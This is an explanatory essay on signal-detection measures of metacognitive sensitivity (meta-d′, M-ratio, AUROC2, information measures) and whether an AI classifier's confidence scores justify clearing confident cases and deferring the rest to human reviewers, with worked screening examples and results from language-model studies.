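# Metacognitive Sensitivity of AI Classifier Confidence as a Ground for Deferring Cases to Human Reviewers

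## Deferral, confidence and the argument to be tested

A classifier is a program that sorts cases into categories, such as mammograms with and without signs of cancer. Many classifiers attach a confidence score to each answer, a number that should be higher when the answer is more likely to be right. Metacognitive sensitivity is how well these scores separate a classifier's right answers from its wrong ones. Psychologists devised measures of it for human observers, and researchers now apply these measures to AI systems.

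If low confidence marks the answers that are likely to be wrong, a hospital or a bank could let the classifier decide the confident cases alone and have staff review the rest. It is less clear whether a good score for metacognitive sensitivity is enough to justify this, especially when the condition being detected is rare and missing it does serious harm.

### What a triage classifier does

A triage classifier decides some cases itself and defers the rest, which means sending them to a human reviewer. A cleared case is one the system closes as negative without human review.

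*Calibrated Trust, Not Sharper Prediction* (2026), a test of methods for combining uncertain evidence, labels the two routes "Proceed" and "Review". Under a good triage policy, it argues, the system should be right on the cases it keeps and should escalate cases it would have got wrong. *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems* (2026) sets two cut-offs on the classifier's output probability. Confident positives and negatives go through automatically, and people review the cases in between. The scheme can be used for medical scans, suspected fraud, or pairs of database records that may describe the same customer.

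Breast screening has begun to work in a similar way. Between March 2022 and January 2024, Elías-Cabot, Romero-Martín and colleagues (2026) ran a trial with 31,301 women that compared two ways of reading the same mammograms. In one, radiologists double read every exam. In the other, exams that the AI rated low risk counted as normal, and radiologists double read the rest with the AI's support. Radiology Business' *Autonomous AI reduces radiologists' breast cancer screening workload in real-world setting* reports that the second approach cut radiologists' workload by more than 60%. Cancer detection rose by over 15%, and recall, the rate at which clinics call women back for further tests, rose by around 14%. Exams cleared as normal add no detected cancers, so the gain in detection must come from how radiologists and AI together read the remaining exams. In September 2026 the Berlin company Vara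 announced European certification for a system that may clear some mammograms without a radiologist's review, according to TechRepublic's *AI Can Now Clear Some Mammograms Without a Radiologist’s Review* (2026).

### Evidence and the decision criterion

Signal detection theory, which grew out of statistical decision theory in the 1950s, describes how an observer turns uncertain evidence into a "yes" or a "no". Landy's handbook chapter *Signal Detection Theory* introduces it with a walker on a foggy night who hears what may be footsteps. Sounds, a faint outline and perhaps a trace of perfume combine into a single number, the strength of the evidence that someone is there. The number varies between occasions even when the facts are the same, but on average it is higher when someone is approaching.

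A classifier's score, written x below, plays the same role. The classifier answers "yes" when x exceeds a threshold called the decision criterion, and "no" otherwise. For a positive case, a "yes" is a hit and a "no" is a miss. For a negative case, a "yes" is a false alarm and a "no" is a correct rejection.

The standard form of the theory is the equal-variance Gaussian model. Scores of positive cases follow one normal distribution and scores of negative cases another, with the same standard deviation. The distance between the two means, in standard deviations, is d′ ("d-prime"), the measure of type-1 sensitivity. Maniscalco and Lau (2014), in *Signal Detection Theory Analysis of Type 1 and Type 2 Data*, set the zero point midway between the means, so that positive cases average +d′/2 and negative cases −d′/2. With a criterion c, and Φ for the cumulative normal distribution, the model gives:

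hit rate = 1 − Φ(c − d′/2)

false-alarm rate = 1 − Φ(c + d′/2)

The equations also run backwards. If z is the inverse of Φ, then

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

A single pair of observed rates therefore yields both quantities, provided that the model's assumptions hold. (Landy measures the criterion from the mean of the negative cases, which makes every value larger by d′/2.)

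The value of d′ reflects how well the score separates the two kinds of case, whereas the criterion is a choice. Whoever sets the criterion can move it without making the classifier any better or worse at telling cases apart. Landy derives the best criterion from the base rate (the share of all cases that are positive) and the value of each outcome. A "yes" should require stronger evidence when positives are rare, and weaker evidence when a miss is much worse than a false alarm. Airport baggage screeners and radiologists reading mammograms face both conditions at once, which push the criterion in opposite directions.

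### Type-1 and type-2 tasks

The type-1 task is to tell positive cases from negative ones. The type-2 task is to tell one's own right answers from one's wrong ones, and a confidence rating is a response to that task. Maniscalco and Lau use the same outcome names for both tasks, so high confidence is a type-2 hit when the answer is right and a type-2 false alarm when it is wrong. In triage, the dangerous event is a type-1 miss that is also a type-2 false alarm, because the classifier answers "no" to a positive case with high confidence and the system clears it.

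Performance on the type-1 task limits performance on the type-2 task. *How to measure metacognition* gives the example of a subject who guesses at random between two options. Half of the guesses are right, but only by chance, so confidence ratings cannot distinguish them from the wrong ones. A classifier with a higher d′ has more evidence on which to base its confidence. Researchers who want to assess confidence separately from classification performance therefore use meta-d′, the d′ that an ideal observer would need to produce the observed ratings, and divide it by the actual d′ to get the M-ratio. Confidence is efficient when this ratio is near 1, meaning that it uses nearly all the available evidence.

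### A running example

Suppose a classifier screens 10,000 cases, of which 2% are positive. Its score x is normally distributed with a mean of +1 for positive cases and −1 for negative cases, and a standard deviation of 1 for both, so d′ = 2. The classifier answers "yes" when x is above 1. This threshold is the mean for positive cases, so half of them fall below it. It is two standard deviations above the mean for negative cases, so 2.3% of them exceed it.

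| | Answer "yes" (x above 1) | Answer "no" (x at or below 1) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive cases | 100 hits | 100 misses | 200 |
| Negative cases | 223 false alarms | 9,577 correct "no" answers | 9,800 |
| Total | 323 | 9,677 | 10,000 |

The classifier is right on 96.8% of all cases. Of its "no" answers, 99.0% are right, compared with 31% of its "yes" answers. The figure for "yes" answers is low because of the low base rate. A positive case is about 7.4 times as likely as a negative one to get a score of exactly 1, but negative cases outnumber positive ones by 49 to 1, so only about 13% of cases with that score are positive.

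Accuracy is a poor guide here because a program that answered "no" to everything would be right 98% of the time. By Landy's formula, a classifier with this d′ is most accurate with its criterion at about 1.95. Accuracy would then rise to 98.2%, but the classifier would find only about 34 of the 200 positive cases.

All 323 "yes" answers go to a reviewer, who has to separate the hits from the false alarms. It is still undecided which of the 9,677 "no" answers the reviewer should also see. Sending none would leave 100 positive cases wrongly cleared, while sending all of them would mean the classifier saved no work. A random tenth, 968 cases, would include about ten of the misses.

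Confidence is supposed to do better than a random draw. The natural measure of confidence in a "no" answer is how far x falls below 1, so confidence is low for a case at 0.9 and high for a case at −2. A deferral threshold is then a second cut below 1. Cases between the two cuts go to reviewers, and the system clears everything lower. Because this measure preserves the order of the scores, it loses none of the evidence that x holds about a "no" answer. The example therefore assumes from the start that the classifier's confidence is efficient, which makes it possible to ask what that efficiency achieves.

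### The argument in five premises

The case for deferring on the strength of a good metacognitive measure runs as follows.

1. The classifier's confidence is efficient: it uses nearly all the evidence available about whether each answer is right.
2. Low confidence therefore marks the errors that matter, which in screening for a rare and serious condition are the misses.
3. Some deferral threshold therefore catches enough of those errors at a workload that reviewers can bear.
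4. That threshold keeps its meaning in the population that the system will serve.
5. Reviewers correct the errors in the cases they receive.

If all five hold, the system may clear its confident "no" answers and defer the others.

A measure of metacognition can establish only one of the five premises on its own, the one about efficiency. The step to "the errors that matter" needs more, because a measure may pool misses with false alarms, and in the running example the false alarms are more numerous and go to a reviewer anyway. The step to a workable threshold depends on how many misses remain, how many cases people must read, and how bad a miss is, and a ratio of sensitivities includes none of these quantities. The last two premises concern patients or customers in a later month and the staff who will review their cases.

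If a premise is false, the inference from efficient confidence to deferral fails, but deferral may still be a good policy. A trial like that of Elías-Cabot and colleagues can support a triage system directly by counting the cancers each strategy finds, without measuring metacognition.

### How close published recommendations come

The five-premise form is a reconstruction. Published recommendations come close to parts of it, and their authors are often careful about where they stop.

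Jon-Paul Cacioli, an independent researcher, comes closest to the argument's opening steps. In *The Metacognitive Monitoring Battery*, a set of tests for language models, Cacioli (2026) writes that a model that gives fewer correct answers but accurately flags its errors "is often the more useful system". The sentence moves from efficient confidence to usefulness without specifying which errors the model flags or who acts on the flags.

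In *Do LLMs Know What They Know?*, Cacioli (2026) recommends more specifically that builders of systems that depend on confidence prefer a model with higher metacognitive information over one with lower calibration error. Metacognitive information measures how much confidence reduces uncertainty about whether an answer is right, while calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy. The evidence comes from four language models answering factual questions. When Cacioli kept only the more confident half of each model's answers, accuracy on that half was between 17.4 and 26.3 percentage points higher than the model's overall accuracy, and ranking the models by this gain gave the same order as ranking them by metacognitive information. With four models, a perfect match would occur by chance one time in 24. The set-up also differs considerably from triage, because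 errors on open questions can't be divided into false positives and false negatives, and nobody reviews the answers that the model withholds.

In *Concurrent Criterion Validation of a Validity Screen for LLM Confidence Signals*, Cacioli (2026) advises "Screen before you deploy" and names routing and safety-critical escalation among the uses of confidence. The screen sorts models by whether their confidence carries information about individual answers. Among 20 language models, those that passed gained an average of 3.1 points of accuracy when they kept their most confident 70% of answers, while those that failed lost 0.8. Cacioli notes that the result does not demonstrate that the screen predicts calibration error when the data change, how people and AI perform together, or how well routing works when some errors are more serious than others. These three limits correspond to the argument's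 premises about population, reviewers and threshold.

Servajean and Servajean (2026) suggest in *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* that if AI systems reported their uncertainty well, people could "strategically allocate verification efforts" to the outputs that the systems mark as unreliable. Their experiments measure the confidence of three language models but include no human verifiers, so they don't test this suggestion. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) finds that an AI with high metacognitive sensitivity can help people make better decisions.

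Lee, Pruitt and colleagues (2025) give the fullest statement on the human side in *Metacognitive sensitivity*, a perspective article in *PNAS Nexus*. They argue that AI systems should report their metacognitive sensitivity along with their answers, because users need it to decide how far to trust a given piece of advice. Their example is an AI that looks for prostate cancer in MRI scans and performs about as well as doctors do. A doctor deciding whether to combine the AI's diagnosis with his or her own can learn from its confidence only to the degree that the confidence separates right diagnoses from wrong ones.

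Lee and colleagues rely on experiments in which pairs of people judged which of two displays contained a higher-contrast pattern. Partners who shared their confidence did better together than alone when their abilities were similar. One of the displays contained the target on every trial, so targets were not rare. Lee and colleagues write that good confidence does not guarantee that people will combine advice in the best way, and that researchers still have to test whether reporting metacognitive sensitivity helps more than reporting the percentage of correct answers. The doctor in their example also looks at every scan and weighs the AI's advice on each, whereas in a triage system that clears cases, no doctor sees the confident "no" answers or can catch a mistake among them.

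Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026) reach nearly the same policy in a different way. Their optimal design automates the cases where the AI is confident and delegates the uncertain ones to people, who see the AI's prediction. They derive this design from how people behaved in an online fact-checking experiment, including how much effort participants made and how far they moved towards the AI's prediction. The calculation also takes into account the quality of the AI's confidence, but that alone does not determine the policy.

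## Measures of sensitivity and efficiency that fix no threshold

Two observers may be equally good at sensing when they are wrong, yet one says "sure" after most answers and the other only when there is no room for doubt. A count of confident errors makes the first look worse, although the two differ only in where they set the threshold between low and high confidence. Psychologists have therefore looked for measures that take every possible threshold into account. These measures are also convenient for triage, because they let people compare classifiers before anyone has chosen a deferral threshold. They would have to support the first premise of the argument, that confidence is efficient.

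### The type-2 ROC curve

In their 2014 chapter, Maniscalco and Lau use the example of an observer with a d′ of 2 who answers "yes" whenever the evidence x is above 0, midway between the two means. The observer rates confidence from 1 to 4 according to how far x lies from 0, with cuts at distances of 0.5, 1 and 1.5. If positive and negative cases are equally common, the Gaussian model predicts these counts for 1,000 answers:

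| Confidence | Right answers | Wrong answers | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 309 | 6 | 98% |
| 3 | 191 | 17 | 92% |
| 2 | 191 | 44 | 81% |
| 1 | 150 | 92 | 62% |
| Total | 841 | 159 | 84% |

Suppose only a rating of 4 counts as high confidence. The type-2 hit rate is the share of right answers that have high confidence, here 309 out of 841, or 37%. The type-2 false-alarm rate is the share of wrong answers that have high confidence, here 6 out of 159, or 4%. If a rating of 3 also counts, the rates rise to 59% and 14%. If a rating of 2 counts too, they rise to 82% and 42%, and if every rating counts, both are 100%.

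Each of these pairs is a point on a graph with the false-alarm rate on the horizontal axis and the hit rate on the vertical axis. The curve from the origin through these points is the type-2 receiver operating characteristic, or type-2 ROC. If confidence were unrelated to correctness, the two rates would always be equal and the points would lie on the diagonal. The further the curve bends above the diagonal, the better confidence separates right answers from wrong ones.

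AUROC2 is the area under this curve. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. The 841 right and 159 wrong answers form 133,719 pairs. The right answer has higher confidence in 90,825 of them and equal confidence in 27,305, so AUROC2 is 0.78. A value of 0.5 means that confidence separates right answers from wrong ones no better than chance, and 1 means that it separates them perfectly.

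AUROC2 depends only on the order of the confidence ratings. Servajean and Servajean imagine a participant who reports 100% confidence in every right answer and 99% in every wrong one. This participant's AUROC2 is a perfect 1, even though 99% is far too high for answers that are always wrong.

### Why AUROC2 rises with d′

With a continuous confidence scale instead of four levels, AUROC2 for the same observer is 0.80. AUROC2 would be 0.66 if d′ were 1 and 0.90 if d′ were 3. Confidence is the distance between x and the criterion in all three cases, so the observer makes equally full use of the evidence.

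*Measuring metacognitive performance* (Guggenmos, 2021) attributes the rise to guessing. When cases are harder to tell apart, more of the answers are guesses, and confidence can't separate the correct guesses from the wrong ones. An AUROC2 of 0.80 could therefore belong to a classifier with a d′ of 2 and efficient confidence, or to one with a d′ of 3 whose confidence uses only part of the evidence.

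Barrett, Dienes and Seth (2013), in *Measures of Metacognition on Signal-Detection Theoretic Models*, find that putting the type-2 hit and false-alarm rates into the ordinary formula for d′ gives a "type-2 d′" that changes with the decision criterion and the confidence cuts even when the evidence stays the same. The formula assumes two normal distributions, but the evidence behind right and wrong answers doesn't follow them, a point Maniscalco and Lau credit to Galvin, Podd, Drga and Whitmore (2003). In the signal-detection model, d′ and the criterion together determine how that evidence is distributed. For "no" answers, for example, both distributions are normal curves cut off at the criterion.

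### Meta-d′ and the M-ratio

An ideal observer's d′ and criterion determine its type-2 ROC. In *A signal detection theoretic approach for estimating metacognitive sensitivity from confidence ratings*, Maniscalco and Lau (2012) used this link to work back from an observed type-2 ROC to the d′ that would have produced it in an ideal observer, which they called meta-d′. Meta-d′ is in the same units as d′, so researchers can compare the two directly.

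The fit starts with counts. For each kind of case s (positive or negative) and each answer r ("yes" or "no"), the researcher counts how often the observer gave each confidence level y. The next step is to calculate how often an ideal observer would give each level. Write m for meta-d′, k for that observer's criterion, and a and b for the lower and upper ends of the range of x that belongs to level y. When the ideal observer answers "no" to a negative case, the chance of level y is

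P(y | negative, "no") = [Φ(b + m/2) − Φ(a + m/2)] / Φ(k + m/2)

The numerator is the chance that a negative case scores in the range for that level, and the denominator is the chance that it gets a "no" at any level. For "no" answers to positive cases, +m/2 becomes −m/2. For "yes" answers, the ranges lie above the criterion, and the denominator is the chance of a score above it. In the example above, level 3 for "no" answers runs from −1.5 to −1, so with m = 2 and k = 0 the formula gives 0.191/0.841, or 23%, which matches the table.

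A computer then searches for the values of m and the confidence cuts that make the observed counts most probable. In practice it maximises the logarithm of the likelihood:

log L = Σ n(y, s, r) × log P(y | s, r)

Here n(y, s, r) is the number of times the observer gave confidence y with answer r to a case of kind s, and the sum runs over all combinations. Every probability is conditional on the case and the answer, so the model does not fit the share of right answers. The answers determine d′, and the confidence ratings determine meta-d′. The cuts must stay in order, with higher confidence further from the criterion.

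The search also needs a restriction on k. Maniscalco and Lau hold the relative criterion fixed, so that k/m equals the observed c/d′, and compare this with other ways of carrying over an observer's bias. With a d′ of 3 and a criterion of 1, the means are at −1.5 and +1.5, and the criterion is five-sixths of the way from the lower to the upper one. If d′ shrinks to 1, the means move to −0.5 and +0.5, and a criterion still at 1 would lie well beyond both. Keeping the ratio at one third puts the criterion at 0.33, again five-sixths of the way across. In the running example, where the criterion is at the mean of the positive cases, the same rule would keep it there for any value of meta-d′.

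Maniscalco and Lau simulated ten million answers from the observer with a d′ of 2 to show how the M-ratio (meta-d′ divided by d′) responds to a loss of information. The observer rated confidence from a copy of x with added noise, which had a standard deviation of 1. The noise did not affect the answers, so d′ was still 2, but meta-d′ fell to 1.07 and the M-ratio to about 0.53.

Maniscalco and Lau describe meta-d′ as descriptive rather than explanatory, since losses of metacognitive sensitivity with quite different causes would give similar fits. They also distinguish absolute sensitivity, measured by meta-d′, from relative sensitivity, measured by the M-ratio (meta-d′ divided by d′). If two observers both have a meta-d′ of 1, their confidence is equally good at picking out errors, but if one has a d′ of 1 and the other a d′ of 2, their M-ratios are 1 and 0.5. An analyst can also fit meta-d′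 to the "yes" answers or the "no" answers alone, which matters for misses because every miss is a "no" answer.

### Measuring confidence in bits

Dayan (2023), in *Metacognitive Information Theory*, proposes a measure that needs no model of the evidence. It starts from entropy, the uncertainty about an outcome. For an outcome with probability p, the entropy is

h(p) = −p × log₂(p) − (1 − p) × log₂(1 − p)

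This is 1 bit when p is one half and 0 when the outcome is certain. Dayan's measure, meta-I, is the amount by which knowing the confidence level reduces the uncertainty about whether an answer is right:

meta-I = h(overall accuracy) − Σ P(level) × h(accuracy at that level)

Dayan analyzes data from one participant who judged which way a striped pattern was tilted. Of 998 answers, 855 were right, so the initial uncertainty about whether an answer was right was 0.593 bits. Of the 420 answers given with high confidence, 415 were right, which leaves 0.093 bits of uncertainty. Of the 578 given with low confidence, 440 were right, which leaves 0.793 bits. The weighted average of the remaining uncertainty is about 0.5 bits, and meta-I, the reduction from the initial uncertainty, is 0.094 bits.

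Dayan considers two ways to turn meta-I into a measure of efficiency. The first divides it by the entropy of correctness, which is 0.593 bits in the example, and gives 0.16. *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models* (2025) applies this ratio to language models and interprets it as the proportion of uncertainty about correctness that confidence removes. It cautions that the ratio should be read alongside accuracy, because dividing by the entropy corrects for only one of the ways accuracy affects the measure. The metacognitive information that Cacioli recommends is the same ratio, and it ranked the four language models in the same order as AUROC2. The second divides meta-I by the value that an ideal observer with the same d′ would reach, which is more like the M-ratio.

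These ratios are easy to confuse because all of them are called efficiency. The observer in the table of 1,000 answers has an M-ratio of exactly 1, but confidence removes only 0.109 of the 0.632 bits of entropy in that observer's correctness, a ratio of 0.17. Most of the uncertainty remains because evidence with a d′ of 2 can't resolve it, not because the confidence is faulty.

Doing without a model could also cause problems for deferral, because the measure ignores the order of confidence levels. *Information-Theoretic Measures of Metacognitive Efficiency*, which tests the approach on a face-matching task, counts this as an advantage, along with the absence of parametric assumptions. But if someone swapped the labels "high" and "low" in the data of Dayan's participant, meta-I would stay at 0.094 bits, while AUROC2 would fall from 0.73 to 0.27. A system that deferred low-confidence answers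 would then send reviewers the wrong ones.

### What "criterion-free" covers

People often call these measures criterion-free, which is true in the limited sense that none of them requires the researcher to pick one cut between low and high confidence. AUROC2 uses every cut the scale allows, and the meta-d′ fit estimates the cuts from the data. In principle, an observer who becomes more cautious about using the top of the scale, but no better at spotting errors, should get the same score as before.

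AUROC2 does depend on the decision criterion, because the criterion determines which answers are right and which are wrong. Barrett and colleagues note that this holds for both main ways of constructing a type-2 ROC. Meta-d′ accounts for this dependence by taking the criterion from the data and holding its relative position fixed.

AUROC2 also depends on how the confidence cuts for "yes" answers line up with those for "no" answers. With a d′ of 2, a decision criterion of 0 and confidence cuts at −1 and +1, the type-2 hit rate is 59% and the type-2 false-alarm rate is 14%. Maniscalco and Lau move the cuts to −1.5 and +0.76, so that the observer is stricter about "no" answers and laxer about "yes" answers. The false-alarm rate stays at 14%, but the hit rate drops to 54%. They consider it an open conceptual question whether this is a loss of sensitivity or only an odd placement of the cuts.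 Their method treats the drop as a matter of placement and so ignores it.

Meta-d′ relies on assumptions about the evidence to be independent of the criteria. The standard version assumes the equal-variance Gaussian model and compares the observed ratings with those of an observer who uses one score for both the answer and the confidence. Assuming that positive and negative cases are equally common, Barrett and colleagues find that meta-d′ is stable when the criteria change, except in relatively extreme cases. They also point out that d′ is hard to estimate when a hit rate or false-alarm rate is close to 0 or 1, because a small error in the rate then produces a large error in z.

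The assumption of normally distributed evidence can affect the M-ratio a good deal. *Information-Theoretic Measures of Metacognition* (Meyen, Göppert and colleagues, 2025) compares three classifiers that are each right 70% of the time on two equally common categories. The first has the same confidence in every answer, and its responses carry 0.12 bits of information about the true category. The second has normally distributed evidence and reaches 0.18 bits. The third reaches 0.40 bits. Its evidence is spread evenly over two overlapping ranges, so it guesses on 60% of cases and is certain on the other 40%. All three use exactly the evidence they have, yet the M-ratio is 0 for the first and 1 for the second, and it would be far above 1 for the third, whose confident answers are never wrong.

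Meyen and colleagues therefore suggest a measure that places a classifier between the lowest and the highest information possible at its accuracy. They think comparisons between people and neural networks are especially at risk, since the two may well have differently shaped evidence. But their measure replaces each stated confidence level with the accuracy observed at that level, so it doesn't show whether the stated number was correct.

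### How the measures perform on human data

For a long time researchers mostly assumed that their measures behaved as intended. In *A comprehensive assessment of current methods for measuring metacognition*, Rahnev (2025) tested 17 of these measures on six existing datasets with a little over 1,000 participants in total. Participants chose between two options in perceptual tasks, such as judging which of two squares contained more dots, and rated their confidence. The measures included AUROC2, meta-d′, the M-ratio, several correlations between confidence and accuracy, and two measures based on explicit models of how confidence becomes noisy, but not the information measures.

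Rahnev first tested whether the measures fall when confidence tracks accuracy less closely. He lowered confidence by one point for right answers and raised it by one point for wrong answers on 2%, 4% or 6% of trials. All 17 measures fell. In one dataset, the average meta-d′ dropped from 1.14 to 0.98, 0.84 and 0.72, respectively.

He then looked at what else affects the measures. The table gives effect sizes as Cohen's d, the difference between two conditions in standard deviations. The last column gives the correlation between the same people's scores on different days, based on 400 trials each day.

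| Measure | Effect of an easier task | Effect of higher overall confidence | Test-retest reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC2 | 2.29 | 0.51 | 0.73 |
| meta-d′ | 2.47 | 0.44 | 0.71 |
| meta-d′ minus d′ | −0.58 | 0.43 | 0.47 |
| M-ratio | −0.18 | 0.27 | 0.42 |

AUROC2 and meta-d′ rise steeply when the task gets easier, as the theory predicts. Dividing by d′ removes nearly all of this effect but slightly overcorrects, and subtracting d′ overcorrects more. Guggenmos had also found, in a much larger collection of data, that the M-ratio isn't fully independent of performance. Response bias, the tendency to favour one of the two answers, had little effect on any of the measures, but Rahnev considers this result preliminary because it comes from only ten people.

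Reliability depends on whether one compares halves of the same data or results from different days. When Rahnev computed each measure separately from odd and even trials, the two halves agreed well with 100 trials (an average correlation of 0.86) and poorly with 50 (0.42). Guggenmos had reported lower agreement for the M-ratio, around 0.7 even with several hundred trials, and Rahnev suspects this was because the analysis mixed different conditions. Agreement between days was much weaker, as the table shows. AUROC2 and meta-d′ agreed better between days than the other measures, but perhaps only because they partly measure d′, which is fairly stable from day to day.

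The M-ratio remains a common default largely because no other measure is clearly better. Three others did about as well in Rahnev's tests, and the rest were worse in at least one important respect. Rahnev expects measures based on explicit models of confidence to replace it eventually. For now he recommends using it alongside other measures, on tasks with a d′ above 1, because dividing by a small d′ gives unstable results. Extreme values are a known problem. Guggenmos found that even among people with at least 400 trials and reasonable performance, 2.4% had a negative M-ratio and 4% had one above 1.5.

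Test-retest figures for people don't apply directly to a classifier, because they depend on how much people differ from one another and on how they change between days, and a fixed program doesn't change between days. The number of errors in the test set is probably a bigger concern. In the running example, a sample of 1,000 cases would include only about ten misses, and a measure that pools all answers could look precise while providing very little information about them.

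Rahnev's rules for excluding participants show how much screening differs from these experiments. He excluded anyone who was right on more than 95% of trials or gave the same answer on more than 85%, because their scores can be unstable. The classifier in the running example would fail both tests, since it is right on 96.8% of cases and also answers "no" on 96.8%. Rahnev also advises researchers to use a single level of difficulty because mixing levels can inflate the scores, but a screening programme has to take easy and hard cases together.

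### When efficiency is true by construction

Many classifiers, like the one in the running example, derive both the answer and the confidence from one score. Under the Gaussian model, the M-ratio of such a classifier is always 1. Fitting meta-d′ means finding the d′ of an observer who derives answers and ratings from the same normally distributed score, which is how the classifier works under this model. Meta-d′ and d′ are therefore equal "by construction", as Barrett and colleagues put it, wherever the decision criterion and the confidence cuts are.

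A developer who reports an M-ratio of 1 for this kind of system has only restated how it computes confidence. The ratio would also be 1 with a d′ of 0.5, at which the best possible accuracy on equally common categories is about 60%. Real scores seldom follow two normal curves exactly, so a measured ratio will usually differ somewhat from 1. With a single score, the difference reflects the shape of the distributions or the mix of easy and hard cases, not information lost between answering and rating confidence. Rahnev similarly advises researchers who study people not to assume that a ratio below 1 means lost information or that one above 1 means extra information.

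Dayan similarly remarks that measures of metacognition would be "nugatory" if observers used all their information for the choice and the same information for the rating, as Bayesian decision theory would recommend. These measures are useful because people don't do this. Someone may notice a mistake just after making it, or may remember the evidence only vaguely by the time they give the rating.

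The M-ratio is more informative about a classifier when its confidence is produced separately from its answers. A language model may give an answer and then state its confidence as a number from 0 to 100, which may not reflect the evidence behind the answer. Confidence may also come from a second program that predicts the classifier's errors. Maniscalco and Lau's simulation is a simple model of separately produced confidence. The simulated observer's d′ was unaffected, but the M-ratio of 0.53 showed that the confidence ratings had lost much of the evidence. The ratio can also exceed 1, for instance if the program that predicts errors has access to a patient's history that the classifier never received.

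So the first premise of the argument for deferral, if true, is an empirical finding when a system states its confidence separately, but follows from the definition of confidence when confidence is taken from a single score. In the second case, the premise adds no information beyond the score itself.

### Equal efficiency, unequal workloads

Suppose the premise holds perfectly, and a clinic with the running example's 10,000 cases wants at least 90% of the 200 positives to reach a reviewer. The clinic considers three classifiers, with d′ values of 1, 2 and 3. Each derives its confidence from its own score, so each has an M-ratio of 1.

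In the Gaussian model, 90% of positive cases score above d′/2 − 1.28. The clinic has to review every case above that point, including a share 1 − Φ(d′ − 1.28) of the negative cases.

| d′ | M-ratio | Positive cases reviewed | Negative cases reviewed | Total reviews | Reviews per positive case reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 180 | 5,990 | 6,170 | 34 |
| 2 | 1 | 180 | 2,320 | 2,500 | 14 |
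| 3 | 1 | 180 | 420 | 600 | 3 |

All three classifiers would clear 20 positive cases, but the first needs about ten times as many reviews as the third. Random selection would need 9,000 reviews to reach 90% of the positives. The first classifier saves less than a third of those reviews, even though its confidence is as efficient as it can be.

The M-ratio can't show this difference because it is designed to remove the effect of d′. That suits a psychologist who wants to compare people's insight regardless of how well they do the task. But a clinic needs to know how much evidence there is about each case, and efficiency is only the fraction of that evidence that confidence preserves. Meta-d′ and AUROC2 would at least put the three classifiers in the right order, because they rise with d′.

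A classifier with inefficient confidence may be the better choice. Suppose the clinic can't see the score of the classifier with a d′ of 3, only a noisier copy like the one in the simulation, with added noise that has a standard deviation of 1. The classifier's M-ratio would be below 1. If the clinic reviewed every case in which this copy exceeded a suitable cut, whatever the classifier's answer, it would reach 90% of the positives with about 2,150 reviews. It would need 2,500 with the perfectly efficient classifier that has a d′ of 2, so choosing between the two by M-ratio would give the clinic more cases to review.

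## What the measures show on AI models

Researchers have tested whether the first premise holds for a few dozen language models that state their confidence. Most of the tests use general-knowledge questions or short texts, and few resemble screening.

### Tasks with two possible answers

Servajean and Servajean test efficiency most directly, because their tasks have two possible answers, and psychologists designed meta-d′ for such tasks. Three language models from 2025 judged whether a sentence was positive or negative in tone, whether it came from speech or writing, and whether it was missing a "the". Each prompt contained one sentence and asked for an answer and a confidence rating from 1 to 5. Each model judged 20,000 sentences for tone and 10,000 in each of the other tasks.

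| Model | Task | d′ | M-ratio | AUROC2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Tone | 3.24 | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| GPT-5 | Speech or writing | 2.31 | 0.87 | 0.73 |
| GPT-5 | Missing "the" | 2.84 | 0.83 | 0.77 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | Tone | 3.24 | 0.69 | 0.80 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | Speech or writing | 2.52 | 0.65 | 0.63 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | Missing "the" | 1.26 | 0.71 | 0.57 |
| Mistral-Medium-2508 | Tone | 3.27 | 0.90 | 0.85 |
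| Mistral-Medium-2508 | Speech or writing | 2.30 | 0.77 | 0.67 |
| Mistral-Medium-2508 | Missing "the" | 1.24 | 0.69 | 0.55 |

All nine M-ratios are reliably below 1, so the confidence ratings lose some of the evidence in each case. GPT-5's ratio is fairly steady across tasks, but Mistral's drops from 0.90 on the tone task to 0.69 on the missing-word task. A ratio measured on one task therefore does not reliably predict the ratio on another, even for the same model.

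AUROC2 closely follows d′ across the nine rows, with a rank correlation of 0.9, so it can reverse the ranking that M-ratio gives. DeepSeek on tone has a lower M-ratio than Mistral on speech or writing (0.69 against 0.77), but a higher AUROC2 (0.80 against 0.67) and a higher meta-d′ (2.25 against 1.77). Servajean and Servajean present the reversal as a shortcoming of AUROC2, but for deferral AUROC2 gives the more useful ranking here.

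*Metacognition in LLMs* (2026), a survey, considers two models with the same calibration error and expects the one with the higher d′ but lower M-ratio to do worse when a system withholds its uncertain answers. That doesn't follow in general, because a large enough d′ can make up for a poor ratio, as in the clinic example. (The DeepSeek and Mistral results come from different tasks, so they don't represent a choice that anyone would face.)

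On the missing-word task, Mistral's M-ratio matches DeepSeek's on the tone task, but its AUROC2 is only 0.55. An ideal observer with the same meta-d′ and a continuous confidence scale would reach about 0.64. Much of the gap probably arises because Mistral used essentially two of the five confidence levels outside the tone task. With two levels, an AUROC2 of 0.55 means that right answers get the higher rating only about nine percentage points more often than wrong ones. Meta-d′ is unaffected by badly placed cuts between levels, but a triage system can set its deferral threshold only between levels that the model uses.

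In a separate experiment without confidence ratings, Servajean and Servajean told the models in the prompt that one of the two answers carried a high risk. In most cases, this made the models less likely to give that answer. The effect was strongest in GPT-5. On the speech-or-writing task, its decision criterion was −1.21 when the prompt described one answer as risky, −0.13 when it mentioned no risk, and 1.00 when it described the other answer as risky. DeepSeek's criterion on the tone task moved only from 0.14 to 0.31 between the two warnings.

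The models shifted their criteria in the right direction, but the prompts did not quantify the harm, so there is no best criterion against which to judge whether they shifted far enough. The warnings sometimes changed d′ as well, by 41% in one comparison for GPT-5. A developer who adds a warning about missed cases to a prompt should measure the model's confidence again, since both its errors and its sensitivity may have changed.

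### Open questions

Many uses of language models don't involve choosing between two answers. In *Do LLMs Know What They Know?*, Cacioli gave four small open models 5,000 trivia questions and 3,000 questions from the Natural Questions collection. Each model answered at seven settings of temperature, which controls how random its output is, for a total of 224,000 answers. Cacioli measured confidence by the average log-probability that a model gave to the successive pieces of its own answer, rather than having the model state its confidence.

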